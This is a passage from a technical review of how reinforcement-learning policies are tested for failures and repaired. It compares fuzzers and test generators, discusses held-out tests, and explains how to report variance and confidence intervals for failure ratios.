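The study measured how many tests each method needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 campaigns. All the policies were well trained and failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests.

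| Generator | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior random testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Quality diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

Prior random testing needed less than half as many tests as random testing in every environment, but its advantage over quality diversity was not statistically significant in the humanoid task.

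The human guess was slightly wrong in Mountain Car. The policy's failures were a little to the right of the valley's bottom rather than at it, and the rewards around them were low. This helped MDPFuzz, which needed only 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 passing tests it was given beforehand. In Cart Pole, where the reward signal wasn't useful, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing.

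With prior random testing, the ratio may also depend on when the tester stops. In Cart Pole, one failure in the first 63 tests gives a ratio of about 1.6%, while the policy failed only 0.23% of random tests. As the method covers the rest of the space more evenly, its ratio should fall towards the ratio for random tests.

### Predicting failures without running the policy

A generator can also learn from old episodes which situations are likely to cause a failure. STARLA, the method in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applies this idea to whole episodes and needs access to the agent's training data.

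STARLA first groups similar states. Many policies, like the Mario agents, estimate the future reward of each action, called its Q-value. STARLA divides each Q-value by a fixed number d and rounds up, and puts two states in the same group if the results match for every action. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 7.2 for left and 3.9 for right becomes (8, 4), and so does a state with 7.8 and 3.4. The agent's Q-values for the two states are close, so STARLA treats them as the same. A larger d makes fewer, coarser groups.

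STARLA then uses these groups to turn each episode into a string of zeros and ones. From this string, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, estimates the probability that the episode contains a failure. A genetic algorithm looks for episodes with a high estimate by repeatedly modifying and recombining the most promising ones. In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes.

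An episode put together this way may be one the policy would never produce, and a failure in such an episode is not evidence about the policy. The STARLA paper therefore calls an episode executable only if the policy would choose the recorded action in every state.

DreamTest, from Xu and colleagues, predicts how an episode will unfold from its starting situation alone. It learns a world model from the training log, which is a neural network that predicts what follows from a given state and action. The network also learns to imitate the agent's actions, so DreamTest can play an episode forward without the simulator or the real policy. At each step t, it estimates the probability dₜ that the episode ends there and a failure score yₜ. The score for the whole episode is the sum over all steps of

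(probability that the episode has lasted until step t) × dₜ × yₜ

For example:

| Step | Probability of lasting until this step | dₜ | yₜ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The score is 0.425, mostly because of a likely crash at step 2. DreamTest averages the scores of several predicted episodes from the same start, since each can turn out differently. A search algorithm then looks for starts with high scores, and the real policy plays the 50 chosen tests in the simulator. The score only helps to decide which tests to run. It is not a failure probability, because Xu and colleagues deliberately showed the network more failures than the log contained.

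DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 parking tests, or 29%, while random testing found 0.5, or 1%. DreamTest got this result with its best search method, hill climbing, which starts from a recorded failure and changes it step by step to raise the score given by the world models. When Xu and colleagues instead used the same world models to score 3,000 candidates and ran the top 50, they found 6.6 new failures.

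MDPFuzz did no better than random testing here, although it had by far the highest ratio in CARLA. With only 50 tests, it had little chance to build up a useful pool.

### Old failures in new suites

Searches that start from recorded failures can easily find the same failures again. In DonkeyCar, where a small car drives along a track using camera images, the genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures in 50 tests on average, of which 33 were exact copies of recorded ones. Its failure ratio is 74% if we count all the failures and 8% if we count only the new ones. The 8% may still include near-copies, because a failure that differs from a recorded one only from the fourth decimal place on counts as new.

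A training log also describes an agent that was still learning. A start that defeated it early on may be easy for the finished policy. Earlier evaluations of failure predictors had treated the recorded results as correct, so Xu and colleagues ran the final agent again from thousands of the logged starts:

| Task | Starts run again | Fail became pass | Pass became fail | Ratio in the log | Ratio for the final agent |
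|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

In parking, the failure ratio in the old log is almost twice the final agent's ratio on these starts. The humanoid's ratio hardly changed, but many individual results did. At 7.0%, the log contained about 746 failures among these starts. The final agent passed 439 of those starts, more than half, and failed almost as many that the log had recorded as passes.

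Further learning may explain these changes, but some may be due to chance, because the final agent ran only once from each start.

### Starts that no policy could survive

Guided generators search for failures, so they may also produce more situations in which success is impossible. Kang and colleagues try to exclude these situations with their second policies. The second policies for Mountain Car and Bipedal Walker passed all their random tests, but the one for CARLA failed 2.5% of its tests.

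This check removes a test only if both policies fail it, which in CARLA is at most about 2.5% of the random tests. Without the check, the ratio for random testing could have been no higher than about 9.1%. There is no known limit of this kind for MDPFuzz, because it searches for difficult situations and nobody knows how often the second policy fails in those. The check may therefore have removed a larger share of the failures from some generators than from others, which may partly explain why the ratios in the table differ.

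The check can also accept a failure that the first policy couldn't have avoided. Other cars in CARLA turn at random, so the second policy may meet easier traffic on the same route. Running both policies several times would make this mistake less likely, but each test took about 18 seconds.

Impossible tests can also lower the ratio if they are removed from the failures but still counted in the total. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tests are impossible and the policy fails 90 of the others. After a perfect check removes the impossible tests from the failures, the ratio is 90/1,000 = 9%, but on the tests that the policy could have passed it is 90/900 = 10%. Kang and colleagues define validity only for tests that the first policy fails, and they divide by all the tests, so their ratios probably have this bias.

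*Failure-Based Testing* instead checks the ranges in advance. It confirms that the hardest starts within them are solvable, and for three of its four environments it supplies expert agents to show that the failures were avoidable. This works well if people can tell which starts are hardest.

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of four Atari games and counted a failure if the game ended within ten steps. They called a test "confirmed solvable" if at least one policy in a group passed it. Between about 40% and 90% of the generated tests were confirmed solvable, depending on the game and the generator. Because the policies were strong, Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the other tests were impossible. Where the confirmed share was lowest, more than half of the tests might have counted against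 a policy unfairly.

### Can other policies take the same tests?

Developers often train several policies before they choose one. Because generating a test suite takes a lot of computation, they may be tempted to build one against the first policy and use it to rank them all.

Building a test suite from one policy's failures biases the comparison against that policy. Suppose policies A and B each fail 2% of random tests, and a quarter of A's failures are also failures for B. If the suite consists of 100 of A's failures, A has a failure ratio of 1 and B has a ratio of about 0.25, so B looks four times as safe. A suite built from B's failures would reverse the ranking.

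Running the same generator separately against each policy avoids this problem, but each policy then gets different tests. One policy may have a lower ratio simply because its rewards were less useful to the generator.

Betten and colleagues measured how well the failures of one policy carry over to others. They trained more than 100 policies for each game, ranked them by reward, and assigned the best ones alternately to a selection group and an evaluation group, so that the two groups were about equally strong. They then ran MDPFuzz against the best policy and had the 20 evaluation policies play solvable tests that a single policy had failed. On average, the evaluation policies failed 88% of these tests in Space Invaders, 50% in Seaquest, 42% in Asterix and 24% in Breakout, where the suite therefore mostly measured weaknesses specific to one policy.

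Their solution is to let several policies choose the tests:

1. Take a candidate test from any generator.
2. Let every policy in the selection group play it.
3. Discard it if none of them passes.
4. Otherwise, score its difficulty as the share of policies that fail.
5. Put it in a grid, as in quality diversity. One axis shows how much the policies' episodes differ, and the other how confident the policies are in their actions at the start.
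6. If the cell is already occupied, keep the more difficult test.

If 9 of 15 policies fail a test, its difficulty is 0.6, and the highest possible difficulty with 15 policies is 14/15. Betten and colleagues selected suites in this way from the MDPFuzz tests. Compared with the failures of a single policy, these suites raised the evaluation policies' average failure ratio by about 17 percentage points in Breakout, 10 in Seaquest, 6 in Space Invaders and 5 in Asterix. Each additional policy in the group adds the same amount of computation but raises the difficulty by less than the previous one.

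The method needs the grid because difficulty alone doesn't make a suite fair. For comparison, Betten and colleagues took the 2,500 most difficult tests without using the grid. In Asterix, the evaluation policies failed 95% of these on average, and a single policy accounted for 91% of all the passes. By these figures, that policy passed roughly nine tests in ten, while the other 19 passed fewer than one in a hundred on average. All the policies earned similar rewards, so this one was probably not that much better than the rest. More likely, many of the tests were variations on a few situations that it happened to handle well. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly over the policies.

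These suites still depend on the policies used to select their tests. Those policies all came from the same training algorithm and may share weaknesses. If they all fail a test, the method discards it, even if a policy trained another way could pass.

Reusing one policy's tests on another may be less of a problem in simple control tasks. *Failure-Based Testing* trained agents with eight algorithms and found that, within each task, many failures clustered in the same difficult regions regardless of algorithm. Each task also had isolated failures outside those regions, which a test suite built around the task's known difficulties would mostly miss.

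## Does a lower ratio after retraining mean a safer policy?

Developers can retrain a policy on the situations where it failed, test it again and compare the two failure ratios. A lower ratio shows that the policy now does better on those tests, but it may have become worse in situations that the tests don't include.

### How the repair works

In their 2024 study, Tappler and colleagues repair Mario-playing policies instead of training new ones from scratch. They need a supply of successful plays to learn from, so they fuzz the reference trace much as in the 2022 study, this time for 50 generations of 100 action lists each, and keep every list that finishes the level. The repair then goes as follows:

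1. Run the boundary suite and note the boundary states where the policy fails.
2. From the successful plays, collect every step (a state, the action taken and the reward) that lies close to one of those states.
3. Let the unrepaired policy play, and store its own steps separately.
4. Train the policy on small batches drawn from both collections. At first all the steps are the policy's own, and the share from successful plays gradually rises to half.
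5. Let the policy play another 5,000 episodes while it continues to train on a mixture of successful plays and its own new steps.
6. Run the suite again. If the policy still fails somewhere, repeat the repair with the old and new failing states together.

In Mario, "close" in step 2 means within the average horizontal distance Mario covers during one test. If a test lasts 40 steps and he moves 3 units per step, that distance is 120 units. For a failing boundary state at position 1,000, the repair then uses successful steps between positions 880 and 1,120.

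The training also pushes the network to rate the action from the successful play above the alternatives. This could damage what the policy already does well, so the share of successful plays rises slowly in step 4.

In the tests before and after repair, 1% of actions are random, to show how close a policy comes to danger. About a third of 40-step tests include at least one random action. A policy's failure ratio can therefore fall after repair either because the policy no longer makes a mistake or because it stays far enough from danger to survive a random action.

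### Five repairs of one agent

Tappler and colleagues report repairs for the third and fourth levels of Super Mario Bros. For each level, they took one agent that had trained for 15,000 episodes without successful plays to learn from. They repaired this agent five times, always from the same starting point, and in five other runs gave it 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training.

Both options use the same number of extra episodes. Two rounds of repair take 10,000, and fuzzing for successful plays takes 5,000. But repair also includes a stage in which the network trains without playing, so the two options may not involve the same amount of training.

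The researchers plot the mean failure ratio as bars, with the standard deviation over the five runs. All the runs for a level start from the same agent, so they can't show how well the repair would work on a different one. The researchers did only five runs because each experiment takes so long. A single Mario experiment takes 12 hours to three days, according to ICSE's *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing* (2024), the conference page for the study's code and data.

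### Level 3: passing the tests and losing the game

The original agent played the third level badly, and extended training improved neither its reward nor its safety. After the first repair, the failure ratio was close to zero, but the agents still earned little reward. They were failing at a point in the level that the test suite did not cover.

An agent can pass nearly every test and still do badly in the game because each test begins by replaying part of the reference trace, which takes Mario to places the agent might never reach by itself. An agent that always dies halfway through the level can still pass all the tests in the second half. The 31 test cases for this level also don't cover every boundary state, because the search finds only some of them.

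Tappler and colleagues used the length of the agents' episodes to locate the gap. For the second repair, they added successful plays from around that point, gave ten times as much weight to imitating successful plays, and increased the training without play from 200,000 to 500,000 network updates. The reward then rose considerably and the failure ratio stayed low. They don't mention adding a test at the point where the agents had failed, so only the higher reward is evidence that the second repair solved the problem.

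### Level 4: failures in new places

On the fourth level, the original agent already earned a good reward, so only its safety needed to improve. Extended training made it less safe, even though it lost reward whenever it lost a life.

The first repair also made the agent less safe overall. The agent now passed most of the test cases it had originally failed, but it began to fail others, and its reward became unstable. Tappler and colleagues explain that the repair had changed the policy considerably. If they had rerun only the tests that the original agent failed, the repair would have looked like a success.

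The second repair fixed most of the remaining problems, but one test case still failed in three of the five runs. The suite has 16 test cases, so one that fails in every execution gives a ratio of 1/16, or about 0.06. If this happened in three runs and the other two had no failures, the mean ratio would be about 0.04.

The researchers conclude that their repair can "reliably improve safety", but the results support this less strongly than "reliably" implies. On Level 4, safety improved only after the second round, and on both levels the evidence comes from the suite that had guided the repair.

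### A ratio of 0.16 or 0.016?

Tappler and colleagues also repaired an agent in a gridworld, a simple maze made of squares. The agent must cross three rooms with doors and lava fields, and it fails if it enters the lava. They ran 5,000 tests on the original policy and reported a failure ratio of 0.16. After repair, the mean ratio was 0.0062, a statistically significant reduction (p < 0.01). Extended training did not reduce the ratio, and its standard deviation was 0.013, which they call exceptionally high.

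The figure of 0.16 is probably wrong. The chart of the same results has an axis that ends at 0.03, so a bar for 0.16 would not fit on it. A misplaced decimal point would explain this. A ratio of 0.016 would also fit the comment about the standard deviation of 0.013, which is large compared with 0.016 but not with 0.16. The study's raw results are public and should show which value is correct.

The correct value makes a big difference to how effective the repair appears:

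| Ratio before repair | Failures in 5,000 tests | Reduction after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 800 | 96% |
| 0.016 | 80 | 61% |

The size of the ratio can suggest whether the policy or the random actions caused the failures. Suppose the gridworld is deterministic and the suite has ten boundary states. If the policy's own actions lead into the lava from one of them, nearly all the executions that start there will fail, which gives a ratio of about 0.1. A ratio of 0.016 would then suggest that the policy's own actions did not lead into the lava from any of the ten states, and that the random actions caused the failures.

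This fits what the researchers saw in the agent's path. The original policy was more likely to enter squares where one wrong move could be fatal, while the repaired policy avoided those squares and reached the goal in fewer steps. So the repair may have given the agent a larger safety margin instead of correcting a wrong decision.

### Repairing and measuring on the same suite

Imagine a level with 100 dangerous places, 20 of which have a test. The policy fails at 25 of the 100, including 5 of the tested ones. A repair fixes those 5 but also causes failures at 6 untested places where the policy used to be safe:

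| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at the 20 tested places | 5 | 0 |
| Failures at the 80 untested places | 20 | 26 |
| Failure ratio on the suite | 0.25 | 0 |
| Failure ratio over all 100 places | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The suite no longer gives an accurate picture of the whole level, as it did before the repair, because the repair concentrated on the tested places. The difference between the failure ratio on the suite and the ratio across the whole level can grow with each round of repair a developer carries out until the suite looks good.

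During repair, the Mario agents learn from other plays through the stretches of the level that the failing tests cover, rather than directly from the test cases. The training therefore still favours the tested places.

As a precaution, developers usually hold out some tests, which they don't use to find failures to repair or to retrain the policy. If they use the results to choose the next repair, the tests are no longer held out. A team that keeps repairing the policy until it passes these tests needs a new set.

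### A repair with held-out tests

Kang and colleagues included held-out tests when they compared fuzzers. They repaired only the Bipedal Walker policy, because they considered Mountain Car too simple and CARLA would have needed over a month of training.

Their method differs from the Mario repair in what the policy learns from. Each fuzzer tested the robot for 12 hours, and the researchers then retrained the policy using the crashes that fuzzer had found. The training memory held 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from the agent's original training. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be sampled as an original one, so crash steps made up about 53% of the steps sampled. The policy was updated 50,000 times from this memory without running new episodes. The retraining data therefore included many actions that had ended in a fall, but not necessarily the actions that would have prevented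 one.

The researchers then ran the same fuzzer for another 12 hours, and also tried the repaired policy on 1,000 random situations that they had kept aside. The original policy had failed 1.6% of these, or 16. They report both the failure rate after repair and the rate of regression faults, which are failures in situations that the original policy had handled. If the second rate is a share of all 1,000 tests, we can also calculate how many of the 16 old failures each repair fixed:

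| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same fuzzer, before → after | Failures in 1,000 held-out tests | New failures among them | Old failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 (−8%) | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 (−20%) | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 (0%) | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| G-Model | 773 → 664 (−14%) | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 (−12%) | 16 | 14 | 14 |
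| QDFuzz | 2,418 → 1,414 (−42%) | 19 | 15 | 12 |

In tests with the same fuzzer, five of the six repairs helped, and the one based on QDFuzz's crashes helped most. On the held-out tests, only the repairs based on crashes from MDPFuzz and G-Model lowered the failure rate. The QDFuzz repair raised it from 1.6% to 1.9%.

All six repairs fixed most of the old failures but introduced new ones, often about as many as they fixed. A tester who replayed only the 16 old failures would have seen the failure ratio fall from 1 to between 0.13 and 0.38. The repair that used crashes from random testing would have looked successful to this tester, even though the policy failed 26 of the 1,000 tests afterward, up from 16.

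Old failures are an especially poor test of a retrained policy because they were selected for making the original policy fail. Betten and colleagues point out that tests tailored to one policy may not be relevant to others, and retraining produces another policy. In Bipedal Walker, old failures could therefore have given way to new ones because the robot's walk changed slightly, not because it learned anything about falling. Retraining a policy on ordinary steps alone would help separate these explanations.

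### Were there enough held-out tests?

With so few failures, chance strongly affects the held-out results. The biggest change came from the repair with random testing's crashes, which fixed 10 failures and introduced 20. If each change were equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, 30 changes would split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time. Chance could even more easily explain the improvement with MDPFuzz, where the repair fixed 12 failures and introduced 9. Kang and colleagues give no standard deviations for the repair results.

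A tester would need about 18,000 held-out tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the failure ratio from 1.6% to 1.3%, assuming a similar number of fixed and new failures per thousand tests. In Bipedal Walker, where random testing ran about 37,000 tests an hour in the main comparison, this would take about half an hour. In CARLA, at 18 seconds per test, it would take almost four days.

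The held-out set may also be slightly biased against the repaired policies. The researchers had already used these 1,000 situations to check that the original policy rarely failed. If it passed this check partly by luck, its true failure rate is higher than 1.6%, and a repaired policy that is equally safe will tend to look worse.

### Testing with a different fuzzer

Kang and colleagues also tested each repaired policy with the other five fuzzers. The table shows the change in the number of crashes found in 12 hours, so a minus sign means fewer crashes:

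| Source of the crashes used for repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −24% | −8% | +15% | −51% |
| MDPFuzz | −11% | −20% | −9% | +24% | −59% |
| CureFuzz | +48% | +26% | −13% | +18% | −58% |
| G-Model | +28% | +15% | −14% | +18% | +3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −18% | −7% | −12% | −12% | −79% |
| QDFuzz | +15% | +31% | −20% | +22% | −42% |

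The table leaves out CureFuzz as a tester because it found between 785 and 804 crashes in each repaired policy, compared with 804 before repair. As in the main comparison, the way it drops starting situations probably limits its count, so the count is little evidence of whether a repair worked.

Only the repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes each fuzzer found. Kang and colleagues think this is because SeqDivFuzz removes similar crashes, so the policy learns from a wider variety of them. That is possible, but this repair left the held-out failure rate at 1.6%.

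They give a similar explanation for QDFuzz, which found 42% fewer crashes after the policy was repaired with QDFuzz's crashes. But QDFuzz's count fell even further after repairs with crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz. It seems to fall after almost any retraining, so the 42% drop is weak evidence that QDFuzz's crashes are especially good to learn from. The policy repaired with them also crashed more often under random testing and MDPFuzz.

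The column for random testing disagrees with the held-out tests, although both use random situations and should roughly agree. After the repair with the crashes from G-Model, random testing found 28% more crashes, but the policy failed fewer held-out tests. After the repair with the crashes from random testing, that method found 8% fewer crashes, but held-out failures rose by more than half.

Part of the disagreement may be chance, because few held-out tests failed. The second campaign also reused the initial situations of the first, so a policy repaired using the crashes found by random testing may have faced situations it had already trained on. The study also doesn't report the number of tests in these campaigns. The count of crashes in 12 hours can fall simply because the fuzzer ran fewer tests, and the failure ratio would have corrected for this.

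### Testing throughout training

Developers could also test the policy during its original training, before bad behavior becomes established. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, using six simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and two driving tasks. They define a bug as a state in which the policy earns less reward than it could, so their bugs are not always safety violations.

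Testers can find bugs without knowing the best possible reward by comparing pairs of states in which one is an easier version of the other, such as the same road with an obstacle removed. A policy should do at least as well in the easier state. If it earns less reward there in all of several attempts, the easier state counts as a bug.

They test the policy 50 times during training, because a state that was harmless earlier can become a bug later. Some training episodes then start from the bugs found so far instead of from the usual starting situations. The probability of this is

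α × (1 − Δ)

where Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, after dividing all the rewards by the largest, and α is a number the developer chooses, usually 0.5 in this study. If three episodes earn 80, 100 and 90 points, the scaled rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, so Δ is 0.15 and the probability is 0.425. When the rewards change sharply, the policy spends more time on its ordinary task.

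Eniser and colleagues compared policies with similar rewards over five runs of each kind of training. Testing during training clearly reduced the number of bugs in Lunar Lander and motorway driving, and slightly reduced it in two gridworlds. The results were mixed for driving through an intersection and for Bipedal Walker. Testing during training also made high-reward policies somewhat less common, though the best ones still appeared.

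The researchers suspect that in a hard task such as Bipedal Walker, the policy quickly forgets how to act from its usual starting situations once it trains on bugs, and then goes back and forth without improving. One of the gridworlds had few bugs to learn from, so the policy risked overfitting to them, and the researchers lowered α to 0.35 for that task.

Before training, the researchers in this study generate 500 or 1,000 pairs of states for each task. They take the extra starting situations for training from these pairs and count the final bugs on the same pairs, with no held-out tests. The bug reductions in Lunar Lander and motorway driving may therefore be smaller for states outside those pairs.

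## Why does the ratio differ between runs, and how should that be reported?

Repeated repairs of one Mario agent led to different failure ratios, and so did repeated MDPFuzz campaigns against one unchanged driving policy. The size of such differences depends on what changes from one run to the next. Four things can change:

- *Chance during an execution.* Traffic in the simulator turns left or right at random, or the tester deliberately inserts random actions.
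- *The test cases.* A generator that draws situations at random produces a different suite each time.
- *The path of an adaptive search.* A fuzzer chooses later tests by the results of earlier ones, so one early find can shape the whole campaign.
- *The training seed.* A policy trained from another seed starts with different weights, explores differently and ends up as a different policy.

The standard deviation over several runs reflects only what changed between them. Kang and colleagues tested one policy in each environment, so their standard deviations don't measure how much the ratio would vary if the policy were retrained. Tappler and colleagues used the same suite every time for the Mario repairs, so their standard deviations leave out any variation between suites.

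### Chance in a fixed suite

Take a suite of m test cases and execute each one n times. If test case i fails with probability pᵢ in each execution, its number of failures has variance n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The executions are independent, so the variances add up. The failure ratio divides the total number of failures by m × n, so its variance is the sum divided by (m × n)². This simplifies to

W / (m × n)

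where W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the test cases.

Suppose the three parking tests from the first section have true failure probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 1. Only the test beside the moving car can pass in some executions and fail in others, so W = 0.16/3 = 0.053. With ten executions of each test, the standard deviation of the ratio is √(0.053/30), or about 0.04.

If a tester assumes that the thirty executions are independent and that each fails with probability 0.4, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or about 0.09, for the failure ratio. This is more than twice the correct value, because the results of two of the three tests never vary.

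### New test cases and new policies

If the generator draws a new suite for every run, the ratio also depends on how many hard situations happen to be in it. Let p be the average failure probability over everything the generator can produce, and let B be the variance of the failure probability between situations. For a random suite, the variance of the ratio is

B/m + W/(m × n)

with W now averaged over all the situations too. B and W always add up to p(1 − p). With one execution per test, the variance is therefore p(1 − p)/m, and the binomial formula is exactly right.

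If each run also retrains the policy, we have to add T, the variance of the policies' true failure ratios:

T + B/m + W/(m × n)

Repeating the same tests reduces only the last term, while adding test cases reduces the last two. Only more training runs reduce the contribution of T, because the average of r independent runs has 1/r the variance of a single run.

To see how much this matters, suppose the generator produces the three kinds of parking situation equally often, so that B = 0.187, and that the true ratios of retrained policies have a standard deviation of 0.05. The tester can afford 3,000 executions per run:

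| Test cases | Executions of each | Standard deviation, same policy | Standard deviation, retrained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.249 | 0.254 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.051 |

If running a new test case takes no more effort than repeating an old one, the tester should run many different cases once each, unless the aim is to study one particular situation.

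The formula gives the spread between runs only if each run has its own test suite. If all the policies are tested on the same suite, an unusually hard suite raises every failure ratio. The ratios may then be close to each other but far from the average over all situations.

### What an adaptive search adds

Random testing in CARLA executes each test once, so the binomial formula should predict how much the failure ratio varies between campaigns. With a ratio of 6.61% and 2,377 tests per campaign, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.51 percentage points. The observed standard deviation across the five campaigns was 0.30 points. With only five campaigns, a value this low or lower would occur about 16% of the time by chance, so the difference needs no other explanation.

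We can make the same comparison for the other generators:

| Generator in CARLA | Mean ratio | Standard deviation between campaigns (points) | Expected from chance (points) | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 6.61% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| G-Model | 7.92% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| CureFuzz | 6.33% | 2.6 | 0.52 | 5 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 3.81% | 2.7 | 0.42 | 6 |
| MDPFuzz | 15.19% | 6.4 | 0.82 | 8 |
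| QDFuzz | 9.02% | 6.2 | 0.61 | 10 |

The failure ratios of random testing and G-Model vary between runs about as much as chance predicts. Those of the four generators that build new tests from earlier ones vary five to ten times as much. MDPFuzz's ratio also varies about ten times as much as chance predicts in Bipedal Walker, where each campaign had about 359,000 tests, so running more tests doesn't remove the extra variation.

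The extra variation arises because tests in the same campaign resemble each other. If the results of two tests from one campaign have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the ratio is

p(1 − p)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For MDPFuzz in CARLA, a correlation of just 0.03 between tests in the same campaign is enough to produce the observed spread, because each test is correlated with about 1,900 others. A campaign of 1,909 such tests gives as precise an estimate of the average ratio as 31 independent tests would.

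This fits how MDPFuzz works. A campaign that finds a dangerous junction early will keep modifying the starting state that led there and crash at the junction many times, while another campaign may never find it. Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes in CARLA by how the car had moved. MDPFuzz found almost twice as many crashes as random testing, but its crashes fell into only two groups, compared with an average of 6.2 for random testing.

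The number of tests in MDPFuzz's 12-hour campaigns also varied, with a standard deviation of 33% of the mean. Even in a campaign half the average size, the failure ratio would vary by chance by only 1.2 points, so differences in campaign size explain little of the spread.

Five campaigns give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation for MDPFuzz could be from about 3.8 to 18.5 points. Even 3.8 points is more than four times the value expected from chance alone.

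### What retraining adds

The gridworld experiment gives a rough idea of T. The failure ratios of the agents that received extended training had a standard deviation of 0.013. If their ratio was near 0.016, as the chart suggests, and each run had 5,000 tests, chance in the executions would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.0018, about a seventh of the reported value.

By this calculation, almost all of the 0.013 spread comes from training, although Tappler and colleagues describe it as a spread between test executions. Removing the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of √(0.013² − 0.0018²), which is still about 0.013. Executing the tests more often would therefore hardly have narrowed the spread, but training more agents would have given a better idea of how safe a typical agent is.

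### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Papers often print a result as a mean "plus or minus" another number. This number can be any of three things:

- The *standard deviation*, s, describes how much individual runs differ. More runs estimate it more precisely but don't make it smaller.
- The *standard error*, s/√r for r runs, describes how far the mean of the runs is likely to be from the true mean. It shrinks as r grows.
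- A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would include the true mean in about 95% of cases if we repeated the whole study many times.

For MDPFuzz in CARLA, the standard deviation is 6.4 points, the standard error is 2.9 points and the confidence interval is the mean ± 8.0 points. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) recommends using the confidence interval to judge differences in performance, and suggests also reporting the standard deviation where appropriate, because the two measure different things.

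Two kinds of interval are useful for failure ratios. The Wilson interval is for counts of independent results. For k failures in N executions, with p̂ = k/N and z = 1.96, it is

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

It never goes below 0 or above 1, and it still works if there are no failures at all.

The t interval uses only the ratio from each run:

mean ± t × s/√r

The value of t is 2.78 for five runs and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The microrobot paper uses 1.96 throughout. With five runs, an interval calculated this way would include the true mean only about 88% of the time.

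The choice of interval makes little difference for random testing but a large one for MDPFuzz:

| Generator in CARLA | Wilson interval, tests from all five campaigns together | t interval, five campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 6.2% to 7.1% | 6.2% to 7.0% |
| MDPFuzz | 14.5% to 16.0% | 7% to 23% |

The Wilson interval for MDPFuzz is much too narrow because it treats 9,545 related tests as independent. The t interval needs no assumption about how the tests within a campaign are related, but it assumes that the campaigns are independent and that their ratios roughly follow a normal distribution, which is impossible to check with only five ratios.

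For someone who plans to run MDPFuzz only once, the failure ratio is even more uncertain, because its range has to include both the spread between campaigns and the error in the mean. Under the same assumptions, that range extends from zero to about 35%.

### When the mean describes none of the policies

The repaired Mario policies for the fourth level show how "plus or minus" can mislead. After the second repair, one of the 16 test cases still failed in three of the five runs. If it failed every time in those runs and nothing else failed, the ratio was 0.0625 in three runs and 0 in the other two. These five ratios have a mean of 0.0375 and a standard deviation of 0.034.

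Two of the five policies passed everything, and the other three had the same specific fault. A reader who sees 0.0375 ± 0.034 will probably imagine instead that all five fail occasionally, at slightly different rates. The t interval runs from −0.005 to 0.080, which includes negative values that a failure ratio can't take. The normal distribution is a poor description of data with only two different values.

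Reporting that the fault remained in three of five repairs would be clearer. The 95% Wilson interval for the probability that another repair of this agent leaves the fault in place is 23% to 88%. The interval is wide because there were only five repairs, and running the 16 tests more times wouldn't narrow it.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals in a similar way. For each of 50 training seeds, the researchers recorded whether the agent reached a later phase of its task in most evaluation episodes. If none of the 50 agents does, the interval for the probability that a newly trained agent will is 0% to 7.1%. With five seeds, it would be 0% to 43%. So a fault that appears in none of five retrained policies could still appear in more than a third of those trained later.

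### Ten executions are not ten scenarios

In the 2022 study by Tappler and colleagues, the right-complex Mario agent failed about 38% of its executions on the simple suite. If the suite had 16 test cases, that is about 61 of 160 executions, and the Wilson interval would be 31% to 46%.

But ten executions at the edge of the same pit all test the same danger. A policy that has learned to jump too late there will probably fail all ten. In the extreme case, where every test case either always fails or always passes, the 160 executions give only 16 independent results. If 6 of the 16 fail, the interval would be 18% to 61%.

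Between these extremes, repeated executions are worth

m × n / [1 + (n − 1) × B/(B + W)]

independent ones. In the parking example, B/(B + W) is 0.78, so thirty executions of three tests are worth fewer than four executions of separately drawn tests. A tester can allow for this by calculating one failure frequency per test case and treating each frequency as a single observation.

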